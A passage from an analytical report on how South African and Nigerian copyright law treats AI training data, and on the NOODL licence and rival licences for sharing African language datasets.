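This gives a developer some basis for an argument, but little that is specific to AI. The infojustice analysis does not discuss AI, and it describes transformative use as taking "a limited part" of a work to make a new one, as in parody, whereas training generally copies the whole work. The developer would have to persuade a court that the majority's approval of flexibility extends to copying on that scale, and the judgment's praise for innovation would not be enough by itself.

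The two sides are closer on "such as" than they sound. The Global Expert Network (2021), which supports fair use, explained in a submission to Parliament that the words were there to open the list of purposes. An open list can still exclude some purposes. The two sides mainly disagree about how closely a new purpose must resemble those on the list, and whether building a commercial product from other people's works is close enough to research. A company that publishes its methods and findings would have a better case for this than one that keeps everything secret.

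The answer may matter first in Nigeria, because its Act uses the same two words and is already in force. A Nigerian broadcaster suing an AI company could cite the South African judgment as persuasive authority for a narrow reading. The company would reply that Nigeria's list is longer and the South African court was interpreting a different clause under a different constitution.

### Non-commercial research under either reading

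The judgment does not change the fair dealing rules the Pretoria group would rely on today, but it might affect how judges approach them. Myburgh describes it as the first in which the Constitutional Court unequivocally recognised copyright as constitutionally protected property, so a cautious judge may want a better reason to read any exception broadly. But the court also accepted that an exception can limit that property for a good public purpose, and research is a purpose already named in the 1978 Act.

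If section 12A becomes law, it should protect the university team in Okorie's case on both readings. *Copyright Reforms are Constitutional* (Currie, Webber and colleagues, 2025), a submission to the court defending the Bill, points out that research is a named purpose there too. The team would therefore not need to rely on the words "such as". Adams & Adams objects only to commercial systems that compete with their sources, and Okorie expects the clause to favour non-profit users. The team could still lose if its tools later replaced the broadcaster's own news.

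Fair use would also close the gap for research on films and sound recordings, because section 12A applies to copyright works in general. A team training a speech recogniser on SABC audio would no longer have to argue that a rule about written works also covers recordings.

Part of the majority's reasoning is less helpful to Okorie. In rejecting the textbook rules, the court said that the state may not meet its obligations "by conscripting private rights holders", a phrase Myburgh quotes. That objection does not apply directly to a public body such as the SABC, but it would make Okorie's argument, which rests on the broadcaster's public mandate, very hard to extend to a private newspaper. Researchers facing a private owner would do better to show that they do not harm its market than to appeal to the public good.

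Unlike American fair use, section 12A also requires users to name the source and the author if the work shows them. Myburgh expects this requirement to narrow the exception. A university that takes its text from one broadcaster could comply in a few lines, and Okorie already asks researchers to do so. A company training on millions of web pages would find compliance much harder, even if every other factor were in its favour.

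The Bill would also stop contracts from overriding its provisions, which could free researchers from website terms that forbid mining. Adams & Adams reports that some parties asked the court to consider whether this rule was constitutional. The court declined because the President had not raised the issue, so a publisher could still challenge the rule after the Bill becomes law.

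## Who should benefit from African datasets: the NOODL licence

African researchers who record speakers or label text usually own copyright in the result, so they have to decide who may use it and on what terms. Many choose an open licence, a set of standard terms that lets anyone use a dataset without asking permission. Masakhane released several of its datasets under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that requires users to do little more than give credit.

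The case for open licensing is practical. A developer in Accra who finds a dataset under a Creative Commons licence can see at once what she may do with it, without the years of negotiation that the Pretoria group went through with the SABC. Open sharing has also helped African NLP grow. Okorie and Marivate put Masakhane's network at more than 2,000 African researchers in 2024. They also count more than 500,000 downloads of KenCorpus, a collection of Kenyan language material that three universities began in 2021. The collection holds 4,442 texts and over 176 hours of speech, according to Lacuna Fund's *Sharing New Lacuna-Funded Text and Speech Data Resources for Selected Languages*.

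Funders make a similar case. Lacuna Fund's *Guidance for Dataset Hosting and Documentation* (2022) asks grantees to make data widely accessible "as a common good", but leaves room for local ownership. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* describes a collection of African speech that the company published under an open licence, while its partners kept ownership of the data they had collected. But owners who agree to an open licence cannot charge or refuse anyone who follows its terms.

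### The objection to identical terms

Okorie and Marivate accept that openness has helped African researchers, but they object to its effect on the people who supply the data. The MakerereNLP project gathered speech in East African languages, some of it donated by volunteers, and published it under CC BY-SA. This licence allows commercial use as long as users give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. A company could therefore build a product from the recordings and sell it to the volunteers who donated them. Okorie and Marivate say the licence permits this, but give no example of it happening.

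Okorie and Marivate also worry about who decides how data is shared, and they quote an Igbo saying to the effect that people readily recommend sharing when the bag belongs to someone else. CC0, the Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright altogether, leaves contributors no say over later uses. A funder that insists on CC0 makes that decision before anyone asks the speakers of the language.

Okorie and Omino (2025) develop this into a general argument in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. An open licence offers a Kenyan university group and a multinational company the same terms, but the company also has computing power, capital and engineers. It can turn the dataset into a product while the Kenyan group is still seeking funding. Identical terms therefore mostly benefit whoever was better equipped to begin with.

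One of Okorie and Omino's stories follows four women, among them Masana, a data scientist with her own startup. They work with colleagues in five countries to build a labelled dataset for 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company uses the dataset for a translation tool, then charges more for the tool than local schools, community centres and Masana's startup can afford. Okorie and Omino based their stories on conversations with African researchers and developers between 2019 and 2024. The stories illustrate the argument but do not measure how common or large such harm is.

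It is also unclear from the story what would have happened without the company. CC0 did not stop Masana from using the same data, and under a stricter licence the schools might have had no translation tool. The harm depends on the company entering the market first and keeping rivals out. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, thinks this is likely because a large company can combine the local data with other data and crowd the market before African developers are ready. That is plausible for a language whose market supports only one or two products.

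Okorie and Omino take their idea of fairness from *Blind SA*, where the Constitutional Court said that the state must sometimes treat people differently to avoid discriminating against them. The court was judging a statute, so the case is an analogy here and does not by itself entitle anyone to better licence terms.

### What NOODL requires

"Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising or developing a community. CIPIT and Okorie's lab launched the licence in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *About NOODL*. The licence is a single document that sets different duties for richer and poorer countries.

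Tarkowski, who analyses the legal text, reports that it defines a developing country as any country the World Bank does not class as high-income. This includes Kenya and South Africa but not the United States. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary of the terms, defines the favoured user as a citizen and resident of a developing country. Okorie and Omino refer more loosely to users "in or from" Africa and developing nations. A Kenyan doctoral student living in Berlin would qualify under their wording but perhaps not under CIPIT's.

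Users in developing countries may use, modify and share a dataset free of charge. They must credit the contributors and release any adapted version under NOODL or a compatible licence. Before sending data to a richer country, they must check where the recipient is.

Users in high-income countries also have to give credit and share alike, and they must provide a benefit before they start using the dataset. The dataset's provider decides what the benefit is. It could be money, computing time, training, or a joint project in which the people who made the dataset help build the product.

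Omino says the licence ensures that the community benefits. In CIPIT's summary, however, the user pays the provider, and Tarkowski notes that the licence does not set out the community decision-making its creators have in mind. This matters because, as Omino points out, whoever makes a recording owns the copyright in it, and the maker is often a researcher. The designers partly address this with a "split sheet", a form borrowed from songwriting on which contributors agree their percentage shares at the start. In a post on The IPKat (2024), Okorie suggests that dataset makers could develop customary splits of their own.

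Published accounts of the licence conflict on commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and developing countries may use a dataset commercially only outside those regions, so they cannot sell products made from it to their own communities. CIPIT summarises the licence the same way. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text, and Omino has described African developers as getting the data on CC0 terms, which would mean no restriction.

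The stricter version would protect speakers from having to buy products made from their own voices. It would also stop an African startup from selling to the customers it knows best, an odd result for a licence meant to help African developers. A court would normally start from the licence's own words, but a careful startup would still ask the provider for written confirmation. It might also ask what "commercial" means, since Okorie and Omino mention selling products or outputs, which does not settle whether a free app with advertising counts.

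A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, but can recover it by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country stops qualifying as developing, its users get five years to comply before they become liable for infringement. Tarkowski objects that the obligation to share benefits does not cover China, where some of the largest AI companies are based. The grace period would allow those companies to keep using the free terms for five years after China became a high-income country.

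### Two companies and a Setswana dataset

Suppose a university in Gaborone publishes recordings of Setswana speech. A startup in Nairobi and an AI company in California both want to train a speech recogniser on them and sell it.

| Licence | Nairobi startup | Californian company |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | May use the data and sell the product, with no duties under the licence | Same |
| CC BY-SA | May sell; must give credit and share any adapted dataset on the same terms | Same |
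| CC BY-NC | Must give credit; needs separate permission for commercial use | Same |
| NOODL | Pays nothing; must give credit and share any adapted dataset under NOODL; may sell, though only outside Africa and developing countries according to Okorie and Omino | Must give credit and share alike, and provide a benefit to the university before use |

CC0 favours whichever company can build faster, probably the Californian one. CC BY-SA would require that company to share any improved version of the recordings it released on the same terms, which could help the startup, but lawyers have not settled whether this duty extends to a model trained on the recordings. Under CC BY-NC, the startup would have to negotiate with the university just as the Californian company would. Only NOODL gives the startup an advantage, but on Okorie and Omino's account of commercial use, the startup loses that advantage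 in its home market.

Location is a rough guide to who ought to owe a benefit. The Nairobi startup may have no connection with Setswana speakers but owes them no benefit, while a linguist at a Californian university would owe one even if she used the data only to study vowels. At a June 2025 panel, the South African technology lawyer Deshni Govender warned that extraction also happens within countries and within the continent, "under the guise of the open collaboration concept" (Digital Watch, *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, 2025).

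### One adopter and several critics

*Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* presents NOODL alongside Lanafrica (also spelled Lanfrica), a language data organisation. Lanafrica's NaijaVoices project has chosen different terms from NOODL's. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)*, at least five of the project's six datasets on that platform carry CC BY-NC-SA, a non-commercial, share-alike licence. Researchers use the data for free, and companies negotiate agreements that return support to the language communities.

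Dholuo speakers in western Kenya were the first to adopt NOODL. After workshops with lawyers and researchers, they chose it for 51 hours of recordings of 59 people reading sentences aloud. *DhoNam* (2025), the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's datasheet, describes this collection, which came out in December 2025. In April 2026 Tarkowski still described NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset, and he reports no money or other benefit from it. Mozilla's Common Voice project, which collects speech from volunteers, has said it will offer NOODL as an option. Tarkowski's criticisms carry more weight than his praise because he is sympathetic to the licence and the Mozilla Foundation, which supported its development, commissioned his report.

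The Maseno centre's wording may make it harder to obtain a benefit. NOODL makes a benefit a condition of use, but the centre's datasheet says users from developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that bring Dholuo speakers translation tools, jobs or scholarships, which a company could reasonably read as a request. The centre also forbids users to re-share the dataset, although NOODL expressly allows sharing.

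A company that did not want to negotiate could use free recordings instead. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of recorded Dholuo speech under CC0, of which reviewers have validated 30, and Google's WAXAL also includes Dholuo. A provider can expect payment only if its recordings offer something the free ones lack, such as better quality or another dialect.

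CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights* describes a July 2025 workshop at which funders questioned whether NOODL and similar schemes could grow without becoming bureaucratic. For each NOODL dataset, somebody has to define the benefit, answer enquiries and check that users deliver it. That is a lot of work for a small university team, and a funder may have to pay for it long after the recording has finished.

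Chris Emezue of NaijaVoices argued at the same workshop for datasets that communities co-own and release under a non-commercial licence by default. Under his approach, the linguist in California could still do her research freely, but every company would have to ask for permission, wherever it is based. The owners could let an African startup use the data for free, but the startup would have to wait for their answer, which it doesn't have to do under NOODL.

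The Esethu licence, from the South African research company Lelapa AI, requires non-African companies to pay fees. A Chinese or Brazilian company would therefore have to pay under Esethu but not under NOODL. Lelapa AI wanted to distinguish Africa from the rest of the world because countries in the Global South also differ greatly in power. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents the licence as a way to sustain data collection and share the benefits with speakers.

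Some advocates of openness object to any such line and regard NOODL as a way of closing off common resources. Okorie and Omino reply that a licence can stay open while asking more of better-resourced users. Creative Commons, the movement's best-known organisation, set a precedent with its *Developing Nations 2.0* licence. Still, "open" usually means that anyone may use the work on the published terms, and a Californian company must in effect negotiate terms that satisfy the provider before it can use a NOODL dataset.

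### When users need no permission

Okorie and Omino quote a seventeenth-century English case in which the judge explained that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". If the Californian company can lawfully use a dataset without permission, it can ignore NOODL's conditions as far as copyright is concerned.

That could happen because the copyright is weak. A sound recording normally has its own protection, but a list of place names or a table of word frequencies may have little. American law protects only the original selection and arrangement in a compilation, not the facts. Dataset makers also cannot license rights that belong to someone else. Gordon and Madekufamba classed 57% of the African NLP projects they examined as medium risk and 37% as high risk, and listed undocumented permissions among the common problems. Putting a NOODL notice on such a dataset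 would not fix those problems.

The company might also rely on an exception. If it copied the recordings in California, an American court would probably judge the copying under fair use, and the company could cite *Bartz* to argue that training is fair. NOODL's providers could respond with *Ross*, where the trial judge counted lost licence fees for training data as market harm. If users actually paid a benefit, that would help to prove that such a market exists, which is another reason the lack of any reported payment matters.

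A contract can fill part of the gap, because it binds a user who accepts it whether or not copyright protects the data. According to the Mozilla Foundation, since October 2025 developers have had to create an account and accept terms of service to get Common Voice datasets, even though many of those datasets are under CC0. The same platform hosts the Dholuo recordings. But someone who receives a copy from a registered user has not agreed to those terms. The Maseno centre's ban on re-sharing tries to keep such copies from spreading, but it also removes a freedom that people expect from an open licence.

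Access controls also help. Even research organisations in the European Union, which can mine works despite contract terms, need lawful access to them first. A provider can decide who gets access to its recordings by keeping them behind a login, but it gives up most of that control if it puts them on a public website.

Speakers may have their own rights, because voice recordings can count as personal information. Data protection law may then limit what users do with the recordings even where copyright does not. Users of the Dholuo recordings must agree not to identify the speakers or clone their voices. Such rules protect speakers' privacy but do not entitle them to a share of any profits.

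Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, licensors may be unable to trace people who break its terms. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers who use other people's datasets. Govender suggests learning from the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which users of genetic resources share the benefits with the countries that provided them. Either scheme could cover users who never agreed to a licence, but only if governments, including those of richer countries, chose to enforce it.

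### Free research and paying companies

Okorie argues that public researchers in Nigeria and South Africa need no licence for a broadcaster's material, and also helped to write NOODL, a licence that makes some users pay. The two positions are consistent for most users. A researcher in Pretoria pays nothing under either fair dealing or NOODL. A large American company has to pay under NOODL, and the fair dealing argument doesn't apply to it because that argument covers only non-commercial work.

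The rules against contractual limits in Nigeria's Act and South Africa's Bill could make some of a dataset provider's conditions unenforceable. This causes little trouble, because the users who could invoke those rules would mostly be in those two countries, where NOODL requires no benefit in return.

The positions conflict over public researchers in rich countries. Okorie argued for freeing the Pretoria group because its work was non-commercial and did not harm the owner's market. A public university in Berlin could give the same reasons for using a Setswana dataset, but under NOODL it would still have to provide a benefit in return. Okorie could reply that the Berlin university has more money, which is a good reason to ask it for help but has little to do with whether its research is fair. Exempting non-commercial research everywhere would remove the conflict and bring NOODL closer to what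 NaijaVoices already does.

The SABC could also use NOODL's reasoning, since it too wanted a share of what others made from its material. But NOODL places the obligation to share benefits on richer foreign users, not on a local university. That distinction is sound for the Pretoria group, but it gives the SABC no reason to let a Californian company train on its archive for free, and Okorie's argument does not require the SABC to do so.

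Researchers would have trouble justifying a NOODL licence for a dataset made from SABC news. Okorie asks people who rely on fair dealing to release their results for non-commercial research only. But on Tarkowski's reading, NOODL would let a Nairobi startup use the dataset commercially for free and a Californian company do so in return for a benefit. The researchers would then be receiving a benefit for sentences that the SABC wrote, and would find it hard to defend the claim that their purpose was non-commercial. NOODL better suits recordings that researchers make with speakers who have agreed to its terms.
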